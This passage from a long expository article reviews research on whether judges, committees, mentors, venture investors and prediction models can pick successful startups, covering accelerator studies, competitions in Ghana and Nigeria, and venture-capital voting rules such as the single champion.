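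The main problem is still that the interview and the discussion happened together. The judges also spent far more time on each startup, gave partners' opinions more weight and used a different scoring method. The interview could have greatly improved the scores while the discussion did nothing or made them slightly worse, or it could have been the other way round, and the results fit both explanations equally well.

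### Startups that an accelerator turned away

Looking only at rejected startups is one way to deal with the effect of money and training. *Evaluation of Early-Stage Ventures*, by Fehder and Murray, does this for MassChallenge, an accelerator in Boston. Judges working alone scored 875 startups from written applications. Within a month, committees watched the founders of the same startups pitch for five minutes, then questioned them for another five. The committee members talked for five minutes before each gave a separate score. MassChallenge assigned judges to startups at random and used the same score sheet in both rounds.

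Committee scores were more closely related than solo scores to how much money startups later raised. Allowing for the wider spread of the committee scores, the results imply a correlation of very roughly 0.30 for a committee's average score and 0.14 for the average solo score. Among startups that MassChallenge turned away, committee scores were still more closely related to funding than solo scores were, although their relationship with funding was less than half as strong. The accelerator's help is therefore unlikely to explain all of the committee scores' advantage.

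This supports Fitzgerald and Ray's finding that scores improve at the group stage, but it has some of the same weaknesses. MassChallenge had already used the solo scores to select these startups, so range restriction made them look less accurate than they were. The outcome also favours any method that includes a pitch, because founders who impress a committee may impress later investors in the same way. The interview and the discussion again happened at the same stage, so their effects can't be separated.

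The two studies disagree about whether meeting as a group turns judges' attention from the founders to the business. It did not at MassChallenge, where a founder's degree from an elite university added about 2 points to a startup's average score in the solo round and 9 in the committee round. Having a woman among the founders made no detectable difference in the solo round but added 6 points in committee, and male and female judges did not differ detectably in how they scored these startups.

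Judges also agreed much more in committee than when scoring alone. When the other judges' average was one point higher, a judge's own score was 0.14 points higher in the solo round and 0.81 points higher in committee. The judges in Fitzgerald and Ray's study also discussed startups, but they still disagreed widely.

### A trial that separates the interview from the discussion

An accelerator with eight judges could find out which part helps. For each startup, it would randomly assign four judges to study only the written file and the other four to read the file and interview the founders. Both groups would get the same amount of time. Each group would then use estimate-talk-estimate, in which judges score the startup privately, discuss it, and privately score it again.

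Every startup would then have four average scores:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| File only | Solo reading | Reading and discussion |
| File and interview | Interview | Interview and discussion |

Years later, the accelerator could check which of the four scores best predicted how the startups did. Comparing the rows would show what the interview added, and comparing the columns would show what the discussion added. It could also test whether discussion helps more when judges have met the founders, which is plausible because each judge may have noticed different things.

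The accelerator's help would be less of a problem here, because all four scores would refer to the same startups. That help could still distort the results if some scores had more influence than others on who got in. The accelerator could avoid this by choosing at random from all the startups it considered good enough. It should also interview some startups it would normally reject on paper, because otherwise range restriction would again make the solo scores look worse than they are.

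If the true validities of two of these scores were 0.20 and 0.30, and the scores correlated at 0.50, the accelerator would need about 700 startups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in validity. The firm in Fitzgerald and Ray's study collected more than twice that many files in under three years. Half-hour interviews with four judges would take 1,400 hours of the judges' time, about half of what the firm already spent on interviews. A trial of this size would include too few extremely successful companies for the accelerator to learn much about them.

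A firm that doesn't want to run a trial could still learn something by having its judges write down their own scores as soon as the founders leave the room, before anyone speaks.

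## How well judges' scores predict startup success

At MassChallenge, committees' average scores had a correlation of very roughly 0.30 with how much money startups later raised, which is one of the better results among studies of this kind. Elsewhere judges' scores have usually predicted less, and in one very large business plan competition they predicted almost nothing. The studies differ in what the judges saw, how many applicants earlier screening had removed and what the researchers counted as success.

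### Venture competitions and global accelerators

*Learning from Feedback* (Howell, 2017) followed 4,328 young companies through 96 American competitions held between 1999 and 2016. Founders pitched to volunteer judges, who scored them without seeing one another's scores. Higher-ranked companies later did better at raising money, employing people and getting acquired or listed on a stock market.

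Winning can help a company succeed, since it brings publicity and often a cash prize, which averaged $66,000. Howell therefore compared companies near the cutoff between winners and losers to separate the effect of winning from the ranks' ability to predict success. Rank still predicted success among winners and among losers.

Ranks can also be self-fulfilling because founders believe them. In 35 of the competitions, founders privately learned their rank. Losing startups that were told they had ranked in the bottom half were about eight percentage points less likely to survive than similar losing startups that weren't told. But the ranks also predicted success in the other 61 competitions, where founders learned only whether they had won.

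This is good evidence that judges who have met the founders and score independently can predict startup success to some degree, but it doesn't show that they predict it well. In a sample of 4,328 companies, even a correlation of 0.05 between scores and success would be very unlikely to arise by chance, though an accelerator would gain very little from using such a score.

At one global accelerator that assigned judges to startups at random, judges could tell better startups from worse ones, but they were 4 percentage points less likely to recommend a startup from outside their own region. By a rough estimate, this bias made them pass over one in 20 promising startups. Better local knowledge is unlikely to explain it, because judges were no more accurate about startups from their own region. Averaging scores won't remove the bias if most judges come from one region.

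Mixing judges' professions may help more than adding judges of the same kind. Rietzler and Zhang (2026), in *Noise or Signal?*, analysed 91,423 evaluations of 19,152 startups, almost five per startup, that applied to a large global accelerator between 2016 and 2024. The accelerator assigned judges at random, so some startups had judges from only one background and others had a mix of investors, entrepreneurs and executives. Among high-scoring startups, mixed panels predicted funding and survival significantly better than single-background panels.

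The judges' written feedback suggests why. All three professions applied similar basic standards but paid different amounts of attention to the market, the team, competitors and execution. In the averaging formula, a mixed panel lowers the correlation between judges. For a rough sense of the gain, if five hypothetical judges each had a validity of 0.20, lowering that correlation from 0.30 to 0.20 would raise the panel's validity from 0.30 to 0.33.

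Rietzler and Zhang also found that investors gave lower scores than entrepreneurs and executives did. An accelerator that mixes professions should therefore give every startup the same mix of judges or adjust the scores for this difference.

### Mentors who read a one-page idea

The Venture Mentoring Service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives free advice to students, staff and alumni with business ideas. When a venture joins, a staff member writes a short summary in a standard format and sends it to all active mentors, usually more than 100 experienced entrepreneurs and executives. Each mentor decides whether to volunteer to work with the venture without meeting its founders. *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) used the number of volunteers as a measure of how promising the mentors found each of 652 ventures.

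Here, a score was less likely than in most settings to cause the success it predicted. The founders never learned how many mentors had volunteered. The service also initially gave each venture two to four mentors, although the median venture attracted six volunteers, so a popular idea got little or no extra help.

About 22% of the ventures went on to make regular sales. A venture one standard deviation above average in mentor interest was 3.8 percentage points more likely to do so. Dividing 0.038 by the standard deviation of the yes-or-no outcome, √(0.224 × 0.776), gives about 0.09, which is roughly comparable to a correlation. That is small for the combined view of a hundred experienced people, even though Scott and colleagues had already controlled for many characteristics of the ventures, which makes the figure closer to incremental validity than to the full validity of the mentors' opinion.

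The link between scores and success came almost entirely from ventures that depend on research and development (hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices). It was strongest for those with a patent application or academic research behind them. For consumer products, consumer websites and apps, and business software, the link was weak and could have been due to chance. The published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, which covers 537 ventures and 251 experts, reports the same difference.

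One plausible reason is that a summary of a medical device contains much of what matters, such as what the device does and whether anyone else could copy it. A software idea is easier to copy and change, so its success may depend more on the founders, about whom the summaries contained little information. If so, accelerators that mostly fund software have a stronger reason to meet founders than the MIT result alone would suggest. But the mentors didn't meet the founders before volunteering, so nobody knows whether a meeting would have helped.

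Much of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry, and from mentors without doctorates. This doesn't mean that an outsider judges a medical device better than a specialist does. Few mentors had relevant expertise for any given venture, and averaging the opinions of 90 generalists removes much more noise than averaging those of ten specialists.

### Judges against surveys in Ghana and Nigeria

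An accelerator could also predict success from a questionnaire. Fafchamps and Woodruff surveyed every owner before the business plan competition they ran in Ghana for *Identifying Gazelles*, so the survey can be compared directly with the judges' scores. The businesses had between two and 20 employees and had been running for nine years on average. Judges first marked the written plans separately. Then, as a panel, they heard a 15-minute presentation from each owner, asked questions for another 15 minutes and each rated the business's growth potential from 0 to 100.

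The judges often disagreed. After the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness, the median gap between a business's most and least favourable judges was about 1.2 standard deviations. Even so, businesses with a panel score one standard deviation higher grew, on average, 0.16 standard deviations more over the next two years, after controlling for starting size and other basic facts about the business.

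The survey predicted growth slightly better than the panel did. Its main measure of ability combined schooling, financial literacy, a memory test, a counting task and the Raven test, a puzzle test of abstract reasoning. Together with questions about credit and management practices, it explained 36.1% of the variation in growth, compared with 33.7% for the panel's score. Basic facts included in both predictions presumably account for most of each figure. Adding the panel's score to the survey measures explained another 1.6 percentage points, about what an independent predictor with a correlation of 0.13 would add. An organiser would have to weigh that gain against several evenings and Saturdays of the judges' time.

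The prize in Ghana was management training, which had no detectable effect on growth, so the training probably doesn't explain why the judges' scores predicted growth.

Judges did much worse in Nigeria. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone studied YouWiN!, a national competition that attracted 23,844 applications in its first year. After a first screen and a four-day course, 4,517 applicants submitted business plans, which averaged 13,000 words. Twenty trained judges with local business experience scored the plans on ten criteria, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each plan. They did not see the applicants' names or meet them. The organisers gave 1,200 winners almost $50,000 each, choosing 480 by score and the other 720 at random from the remaining semi-finalists.

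That lottery let the researchers follow more than 1,000 businesses that had good scores but no prize. The judges' scores did not predict these businesses' survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. Among the winners, businesses with higher scores had slightly more employees, but that relationship weakened and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the larger grants that high scorers received.

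Among businesses without a prize, one at the 90th percentile ended up with 13 times as many employees as one at the 10th. The judges' scores also varied widely, from 2 to 73 out of 100. With around 1,000 businesses, even a correlation of 0.10 would probably have shown up.

McKenzie and Sansone then tested several formulas. They fitted each one to 80% of the businesses and used it to predict the outcomes of the rest. For businesses without a prize, the share of survival predictions that were correct was as follows.

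| Basis of the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Assuming every business survives | 58.8% |
| Judges' score | about 59% |
| LASSO (machine learning, 566 possible predictors) | 60.2% |
| McKenzie's earlier formula, with a handful of survey questions | 63.9% |
| Support vector machine (machine learning, 566 possible predictors) | 66.2% |
| Formula based on the Ghana survey | 67.1% |
| Raven test alone | 67.1% |

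A twelve-question puzzle test did as well as anything else. Machine learning did not clearly outperform a few sensible variables, and most of the predictors that one algorithm relied on resembled those the economists had already chosen. This extends the finding from hiring that simple formulas tend to beat experts, but 67% is not much better than 59%. Even the best models typically identified only about 20% of the businesses that ended up in the top tenth. Picking a tenth of the businesses at random would find 10% of them.

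This evidence doesn't give accelerators good reason to adopt puzzle tests. Among winners, who are more like an accelerator's companies because they received money, ability did not predict success. Every method explained less than 4% of the variation in winners' sales and profits.

Men and older applicants did better, and the judges couldn't see applicants' names, sex or age. But the formulas still predicted success better than the judges after the researchers removed sex and age, so earlier screening is a better explanation for part of the judges' failure. Only 5.5% of young Nigerians had a university education, compared with 64% of the applicants invited to the course, so the first screen had already removed much of the variation in education that could have helped predict success.

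The quality check may also have made the scoring look more reliable than it was. A second team re-marked 204 plans, and its average score was within 0.4 points of the original average. This shows that the two teams were about equally generous on average, but pattern noise could still have been large. Each plan also seems to have had a single main judge, whereas Ghana's panels had three or four.

The mark for the applicant's "ability to manage", one of the ten criteria, did better than the total. Among businesses without a prize, it predicted all four outcomes, even after a correction for testing many criteria, but it predicted nothing among winners. The judges' final mark, for their overall sense of the business's promise, predicted nothing, unlike the closing judgement in the Israeli army. Army interviewers, however, had met the recruits, and the army assessed many of them in jobs it understood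 well.

Ghana's judges may have been more successful because they met the owners. But they were also judging established businesses, while 63% of the Nigerian applicants wanted to start new ones. A business with a nine-year history gives a judge more evidence to assess.

### One investor's 8,000 deals

Competition judges usually have no money at stake, unlike venture capital firms. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) uses the records of a Chicago venture capital firm that considered 8,815 young companies between 2015 and 2021. The firm analysed 366 of them in depth, scored those on four factors and invested in 114.

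The firm was clearly better than chance at picking companies. Roughly 10% of all the companies it considered later raised at least $10 million in venture capital, compared with 15% of those it analysed but turned down and 32% of those it backed. The firm's own first investments, typically between $35,000 and $375,000, were far too small to bring a company's total to $10 million. Its backing may have attracted other investors, but it described itself as fairly passive, so Jang and Kaplan think selection explains most of the difference.

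Tripling the base rate is a good result for an investor, but two thirds of the firm's choices still didn't reach $10 million. In a 2014 study, William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found that a successful venture firm's scores at the time of investment were unrelated to how its investments turned out. They compared only companies that firm had already chosen, where range restriction is severe, which helps reconcile the two results.

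The four scores covered the team, the market, the product and the prospects for further funding or a sale. The team score best predicted whether a company would raise at least $1 million, but it did not predict whether the company would raise $10 million, survive or fail. Market and product scores predicted these later outcomes better, although the results were noisy. In an earlier version of the paper, Jang and Kaplan report that companies were especially likely to succeed if they scored well on the market and on either the team or the product. The team may therefore matter mainly when the market is good.

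In Howell's competitions, by contrast, the team rank was the strongest predictor of success. The two results may be compatible if early funding depends partly on how much other investors like the founders. This may also have made the MassChallenge committees look better at judging startups than they were. An accelerator whose companies all raise a seed round soon after graduating therefore has weaker evidence of its own good judgement than it might think.

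Even large funding rounds are an imperfect measure of success. One of the firm's companies raised less than $1 million, which makes it a disappointment by the measure above. It was then sold for almost 70 times what the firm had invested, by far the highest reported return. If the firm had put the same amount into each of the 89 investments with reported returns, this company would have provided about a quarter of the total proceeds.

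### A model against French investors

Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, asked whether investors could have chosen better with the information available when a company began. They used government surveys of 121,936 French companies founded in 1998, 2002, 2006 and 2010, most of which never had venture capital. They trained an algorithm on companies from the first three years and tested it on those from 2010.

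Investors' choices matched the algorithm's predictions fairly well. The median venture-backed company ranked at the 83rd percentile for predicted chance of a successful sale or stock market listing. But investors also backed companies that the algorithm predicted would do badly, and they did. Dropping the half of their portfolio with the worst predictions would have raised investors' average return multiple by an estimated 40%. Putting all the money into the 1% of companies with the best predictions would have raised it by nearly 200%.

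The second figure is probably much too high. Most of the companies in that top 1% had no venture investors, so Lyonnet and Stern had to estimate what an investor would have earned. Many of the founders may not have wanted an investor or accepted one on those terms. When the researchers considered only companies in the same industries and places as venture-backed ones, the estimated gain fell to 50%. The 40% gain from dropping the weakest half is more convincing because those founders had accepted venture investment, although investors would usually have to find other companies to replace the ones they dropped.

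The algorithm also showed which traits investors overrated. Male founders were 1.4 times as likely to get funding as their chances of a successful exit justified, founders in Paris twice as likely and graduates of elite schools three times as likely. All three groups did succeed more often than others, but investors overestimated the difference.

It is easy to overestimate how well a founder's elite education predicts a startup's success. Suppose 1% of startups become very successful, and half of these have founders from elite schools, compared with 10% of the rest. A startup with a founder from an elite school then has a 4.8% chance of becoming very successful. That is almost five times the average, but more than 95% of such startups still won't become very successful. An investor who thinks about famous successes sees that half of them had founders from elite schools, and can easily forget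 how many failures did too.

These results look better for machine learning than the Nigerian ones, but the prediction tasks were different. In Nigeria, the competition had already screened the applicants, and the algorithms had only about 1,000 businesses in each group to work with. The French researchers had a hundred times as many companies, with no prior screening. An accelerator with a few hundred past applicants is closer to the Nigerian case and would probably do as well with a short, sensible checklist as with machine learning. Models may also be better at some parts of selection than others. Lyonnet and Stern cite a 2023 study by Maxime Bonelli, who found that venture firms that rely on data were better at avoiding failures but less likely to pick huge successes.

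Any test on past startups can be unreliable if the predictions draw on information about the outcomes. Jang and Kaplan make this criticism of another study of American investors, which used a commercial database that describes companies as they are now, not as they were when investors chose them. Language models are especially prone to this problem because their training data may include news about how the startups turned out. Removing a company's name is not enough if its product or its founder's career identifies it. For example, a model might recognise Airbnb from a plan to rent out air mattresses and recall its success instead of predicting it. A sound test would use startups whose outcomes became known only after the model's training data ended, or would record predictions now and wait. The model would be years out of date by the time the results came in, so a good result would provide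 little direct evidence about the models then in use.

### An accelerator that became stricter

If scores predict so little, an organisation might try to improve its choices by screening harder, as the Finnish accelerator AppCampus did. AppCampus, which Microsoft, Nokia and Aalto University founded in 2012, gave grants of €20,000 to €70,000 to developers of Windows phone apps and changed its selection process twice in under three years. *Selection Regimes and Selection Errors* (Sharapov and Dahlander, 2025) traced what happened to the apps in all 3,580 eligible submissions, including those AppCampus rejected.

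At first, a board of four discussed each eligible idea and voted, looking mainly for novelty. When the board couldn't keep up, AppCampus let individual employees make recommendations, which the chief executive reviewed. It also began to give more weight to developers' track records. In the final process, Microsoft's local partners invited about ten teams at a time to a two-day camp and put forward the best one to three. AppCampus employees then evaluated those teams again, with a strong emphasis on past success.

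| | Board discussion | Individual employees | Camps, then employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,774 | 1,137 | 669 |
| Funded | 143 | 100 | 184 |
| Funded apps that failed | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Funded apps with over 500,000 downloads | 5.6% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| Rejected apps with over 500,000 downloads | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

An app counts as a failure here if it never came out or had fewer than 10,000 downloads.

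When AppCampus replaced its board's discussion with one employee's recommendation, the share of failures fell. After adjusting for differences between the submissions, Sharapov and Dahlander found no clear difference in how well the two processes separated good ideas from bad ones. A board member had told them that discussion sometimes showed him something he had "totally missed" when voting alone by email. He may well have been right about those cases, but if discussion had often improved decisions in this way, choices would probably have got worse when the board stopped meeting. The comparison is imperfect because the criteria also changed and employees could still take difficult cases to a weekly meeting.

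The final process attracted better submissions, but selection among them was less accurate. Funded apps were about 15 times as likely as rejected ones to pass 500,000 downloads under the board, but only about three times as likely with the camps. After adjustment for other differences, funded ideas' chance of reaching that mark was 3.8 percentage points higher than that of rejected ideas in the first two periods, and only 0.4 points higher in the last.

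A larger share of the funded apps still succeeded under the strict process than before, because the pool was better. The figures also leave out the teams that the camps turned away, so they test only the last step of the process. Range restriction alone would therefore make the employees look less accurate. Sharapov and Dahlander adjusted for many differences in the pool, but they think two other things went wrong.

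One was that AppCampus gave too much weight to past success. Of the 12 apps rejected in the final period that later passed 500,000 downloads, employees turned down five because the team lacked a track record. They rejected none for that reason under the board. Some of the successful developers they favoured had been lucky the first time, and their next apps did about as well as anyone else's.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, explain why the most spectacular past success can be weak evidence of skill. In their model, half of all firms are skilled, which adds one point to their performance, and luck adds or subtracts a random amount. If a firm's performance is p, and f gives the relative likelihood of each amount of luck, then

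odds that the firm is skilled = f(p − 1) / f(p)

How strongly an outstanding result indicates skill depends on how luck is distributed. If luck follows a bell curve, very good luck is so rare that an outstanding result almost has to involve skill. If luck has heavy tails, meaning that enormous luck occasionally happens, an outstanding result is mostly due to luck, whether or not the firm is skilled. The table applies the formula to the two kinds of luck that Denrell and colleagues simulated.

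| Past performance | Chance of skill, bell-curve luck | Chance of skill, heavy-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 67% |
| 1.6 | 75% | 72% |
| 3 | 92% | 67% |
| 10 | over 99% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99% | 51% |

When luck is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme luck is more common than a bell curve would predict, a moderately good result is the best sign of skill, while an extremely good one is barely better than chance at identifying skilled people. App downloads and startup returns look much closer to heavy-tailed than to a bell curve. An accelerator that ranks founders by the size of their last success may therefore be choosing the luckiest.

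The number of successes is a better sign of skill than their size, provided that luck is independent each time. When Denrell and colleagues redrew every firm's luck in each period and kept removing the worst performers, the share of skilled firms among the survivors rose steadily, even with heavy tails. When luck was permanent, the share rose at first and then fell back towards half. A developer with three moderately popular apps would therefore be a better bet than one with a single huge hit, unless the later two sold because the first was famous.

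Luck can last in this way, at least for investors. In *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, Jackson and Strebulaev (2026) estimate that 5% of American venture capitalists have made 90% of the profits. Investors with more past successes are more likely to succeed again, which suggests skill. But they also compared investors who narrowly made the Forbes Midas List, an annual ranking of the top 100, with those who narrowly missed it. Over the next few years, those on the list had about 10% more success relative to the average, mainly from new investments in highly valued companies. Being listed can't have improved their judgement, so it probably gave them access to better deals. An investor's excellent record is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks.

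The other problem was that developers responded when AppCampus announced on its blog in August 2013 that it would favour teams with a record of successful apps. Such teams usually had other ways to fund their best ideas, and knew better than AppCampus which ideas those were. They could use their reputation to get a grant for a weaker project, which economists call adverse selection, or take the money and give the app little attention.

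The evidence for it is suggestive. Employees' notes on failed apps mention signs of low commitment in no cases under the board, one in the middle period and six in the last, when one studio had moved on to other games. Failures also increasingly involved apps that were released but found few users, rather than apps that teams couldn't finish. But six out of 109 failures is few, and employees may have started recording such complaints only once they expected more from the teams.

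The new criteria and the announcement each coincided with somewhat more failures among funded apps, but neither explains the whole decline. The gap in success between funded and rejected apps closed only after AppCampus added the camps, which made teams pass the track-record test more than once. When several people apply the same criterion, it carries more weight, so any flaw in it affects the selection more.

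Adverse selection was probably worse at AppCampus than it would be at a famous accelerator. Windows was the third most popular phone platform, so a developer with a great idea had good reason to release it on Apple's or Google's platform first. Founders who see an accelerator as their best option have no reason to hold back their best company. A programme that wants to rely on track records should therefore first find out where its strongest applicants would otherwise go.

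## Average scores, disagreement and the single champion in venture capital

Many venture investors distrust choosing startups by average score because it favours those that nobody dislikes over those that one partner thinks could be enormous. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) quotes Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, complaining that scoring by all the partners produces "the mush in the middle, with no big flaws but no great strengths". He points out that Google, Facebook, eBay and Oracle all had massive flaws when they were young. These examples prove little by themselves, because there is no record of how many startups with massive flaws and one great strength failed.

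The better argument comes from how venture returns are distributed. Malenko and colleagues obtained the returns on 8,603 funding rounds of American startups from Correlation Ventures, an investment firm that one of them advises and invests in. The table shows what investors got back as a multiple of their original stake. Seed rounds are the earliest, followed by Series A, B and so on.

| Percentile of rounds | Seed | Series A | Series B | Series C and later |
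|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 75th | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 90th | 3.3 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 95th | 8.8 | 20 | 11 | 6.2 |
| 99th | 125 | 78 | 36 | 20 |

At least three quarters of the seed rounds returned nothing, but one in 100 returned 125 times the stake or more. A seed investor who misses one of those gives up more than she would lose on 120 complete failures. The exact figures are uncertain because the data cover only startups that had exited by the end of 2019, and the return was known for fewer than half of their rounds.

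### How large venture firms vote

Malenko and colleagues surveyed managing partners at 55 of the largest American venture firms and got answers from 35. At seed stage, 60% of the firms let a single partner make an investment whatever the others think. Another 30% let a single partner go ahead unless somebody vetoes it. In practice, 90% of the firms said one enthusiastic champion was enough to get a seed deal done, whatever the formal rule, so vetoes seem to be rare.

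The same firms vote differently on older companies. Only 20% use the pure champion rule for early-stage investments (Series A and some Series B), and the share is even lower for later ones, where most firms require a majority or unanimity. Most of the firms invest at every stage, so bold firms specialising in young companies and cautious firms in older ones can't explain the change.

The survey is good evidence that large investors believe in champions at seed stage, but it doesn't show that they are right, because Malenko and colleagues did not compare the returns of firms that used different rules.

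### One exceptional quality or several good ones

Malenko and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain the firms' behaviour. In the model, a startup's value is the sum of many separate qualities, such as its technology, the demand for its product and the skill of its managers. Each partner judges one quality perfectly and knows nothing about the rest. The qualities are worth zero on average, so a typical startup isn't worth the cost of investing. The partners vote yes or no at the same time, and the firm invests if at least k of them vote yes. With five partners, k is 1 under the champion rule, 3 under majority rule and 5 under unanimity.

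The best choice of k depends on how common extreme qualities are. A startup could reach a value of 100 points through one quality worth 100, or through two worth 50 each. Suppose a startup has five qualities and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being worth at least 100. The table compares a bell curve to a power law with an exponent of 1.7, the kind of heavy-tailed distribution Malenko and colleagues use in their example.

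| | Bell curve | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| At least one quality worth 100 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| At least two qualities worth 50 | 3.3% | 0.01% |

Two good qualities are almost seven times as likely as one exceptional quality with a bell curve, but with the heavy tail, one exceptional quality is about 47 times as likely as two good ones. Mathematicians call the heavy-tailed pattern the catastrophe principle. For example, a single huge claim, rather than many fairly big ones, may well cause an insurer's worst year.

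If startups are like this, four of the five partners will see only ordinary qualities in a future superstar, and a majority vote may well reject it. Under the champion rule, the one partner who sees the exceptional quality can approve the deal alone. But the rule misses startups that are fairly good in every respect, which a majority would accept. Malenko and colleagues prove that the champion rule is still the best of these voting rules if enough of the total value comes from superstars.

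By the same reasoning, unanimity is the safest rule when the danger is a rare disaster caused by a single flaw, because one partner who sees the flaw can stop the deal. This could apply to lending or late-stage investing, where there is less to gain but still a lot to lose.

### Why champions should be hard to please

A single yes vote does not come cheaply in this model. A partner's vote matters only when it tips the decision, so she should consider what the other votes must be in that case. Under the champion rule, her yes makes a difference only if everyone else has voted no, which is bad news about the qualities she can't see. With N partners, she should vote yes only if her quality is worth at least

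cost − (k − 1) × average quality behind the other yes votes − (N − k) × average quality behind the no votes

Suppose an investment needs 10 points to break even, and that the qualities behind yes votes are worth 5 points on average and those behind no votes −1. With five partners and a majority rule, a partner's vote is decisive when the others split two to two, so she needs to see a quality worth 10 − 2 × 5 + 2 × 1, or 2 points. Under the champion rule, her vote is decisive when the other four vote no, so she needs 10 + 4 × 1, or 14 points. In practice the two averages would also change with the rule, but the champion would still need to see a higher quality.

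This works only if partners care more about the firm's returns than about their own deals. Malenko and colleagues also consider partners who give extra weight to what they have seen themselves, because they distrust their colleagues' judgement or want to look important. In the extreme case, each partner ignores the other qualities and votes yes whenever the quality she has seen is worth its share of the cost, which is 2 points here. Under the champion rule, the firm would then buy any startup with a single quality worth 2 points, when it should have demanded 14. A majority rule limits this damage, and Malenko and colleagues suggest this may be why big companies seldom seem to let one manager's enthusiasm decide which research to fund.

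### Two startups and a ten-point scale

The model is about votes, but many accelerators and some venture firms use scores. Suppose five partners each judge one quality of two startups, first by scoring it from 0 to 10 and then by estimating how many millions of dollars it adds to the startup's value.

| Quality | Startup A, score | Startup B, score | Startup A, estimate | Startup B, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
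| Technology | 7 | 10 | 3 | 60 |
| Customers | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Founders | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Competitors | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Costs | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 3 | 12.8 |

A has the higher average score, and if partners vote yes at 7 or more, A wins by five votes to one. B wins under a champion rule that requires a 10. But B also wins, by a wide margin, when the dollar estimates are averaged. The ten-point scale understates the value of B's technology because good and astonishing are only three points apart on it.

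Averaging is a better rule than Andreessen's complaint suggests. In the model, value is the sum of the qualities, so adding up honest estimates on an open-ended scale would be the best rule. Malenko and colleagues accept that partners who had the same aims and could talk freely would tell one another what they had seen and wouldn't need to vote. The champion rule is the best of the yes-or-no rules, and it may also beat averaging when scores are on a short scale.

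In practice, one partner's wild guess can decide the outcome when estimates are open-ended, and the champion rule has the same problem. Suppose five startups in 1,000 have an exceptional quality, and the right partner recognises it four times out of five. Suppose also that each of five partners wrongly sees something exceptional in 2% of the ordinary startups. Together they will champion about 100 startups, four of which will be exceptional. That is eight times better than picking at random, but a firm investing in 25 of these could expect only one exceptional startup.

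Adding partners makes this worse unless the new partners can recognise something the others can't. The average committee in the survey had 10.4 partners. If ten partners made mistakes at the same rate, they would champion about 186 startups, still with only about four exceptional ones among them. Extra judges reduce the effect of each person's errors when scores are averaged, but under the champion rule each one can add more mistaken picks.

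### The chance of a tenfold return

Malenko and colleagues illustrated the model numerically with a hypothetical fund that has five partners and makes 25 investments. Each startup has 20 relevant qualities, of which the partners can see five, and half of all startups fail regardless of their qualities. They scaled the values of the qualities so that the champion rule accepts one startup in 100.

| | Champion | Majority | Unanimity |
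|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one investment returns at least 10 times the stake | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.65% |
| Chance that at least one of 25 does | 55.7% | 20.2% | 15% |

The second row follows from the first. Under the champion rule, for example, the chance that all 25 investments fall short is 0.968²⁵, or about 44%. If a return must still be tenfold after discounting for the investor's five-year wait, the fund's chances fall to about 26%, 7% and 5%, but the champion rule still gives the best chance.

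Even the champion rule misses most superstars in this example. The partners see only a quarter of the qualities, so about three quarters of the most extreme startups owe their value to a quality none of them can judge.

The size of the gap between the rules depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Malenko and colleagues acknowledge that treating the partners' information as unrelated exaggerates it. Real partners read the same slide deck and meet the same founders, so if one is thrilled, the others will often be at least interested. The model also assumes that partners never misjudge the qualities they specialise in, but real partners do.

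It is also uncertain whether the partners' information has heavy tails. The researchers could observe only returns, which would look just as lopsided if the winners had been ordinary startups that got very lucky after the investment. No voting rule could have identified those startups in advance. The champion rule helps only if a future superstar already has some extraordinary quality that one partner can see.

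These figures come from the 2020 version of the paper. The Journal of Finance accepted a revised version, *Catching outliers* by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, in July 2024. *Catching outliers* keeps the main conclusion that champions are best when project values have heavy enough tails and that more agreement is better otherwise. It also reports that the firms say they use the rule to "catch outliers".

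### When judges disagree about a startup

If great startups look ordinary to most judges and brilliant to a few, disagreement should be a good sign. Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, tested this with 2,650 startups from 67 venture competitions, some of which Howell had used to study whether judges' rankings predict success. At least three judges scored each startup from 1 to 7, usually on about two dozen criteria. Gius left out rounds in which the judges did not score individually, and measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the judges' average scores for a startup.

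Disagreement among judges scoring the same startup accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between startups accounted for the remaining 38%.

Among startups with the same average score, those that divided the judges did better. Startups whose judges disagreed 20% more than usual later raised about a third more money. They were also about two percentage points more likely to have yearly revenues of at least $1 million, and the data company PitchBook forecast that their chance of being sold or listed was about two points higher.

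The average score was still a better guide than disagreement among the judges. The table uses Gius's estimates to compare a startup whose average score is one standard deviation higher (0.87 points) with one whose judges disagree by one standard deviation more (0.45 points). Crunchbase, another data company, ranks startups by prominence.

| Outcome | Higher average score | More disagreement |
|---|---|---|
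| Forecast chance of a sale or listing | +14 points | +4 points |
| Chance of at least $1 million in yearly revenue | +9 points | +5 points |
| Crunchbase rank | +10 percentiles | +2 percentiles |

Some of the average score's advantage is self-fulfilling, because high scorers win prizes and publicity. Even so, an accelerator that selected startups for disagreement alone would be using the weaker signal. The estimates suggest that one extra point of standard deviation is equivalent to between 0.4 and 1.1 points of average score, depending on the outcome. A startup that splits the judges can therefore deserve a place ahead of one with a slightly higher average, but probably not ahead of one that nearly every judge loves.

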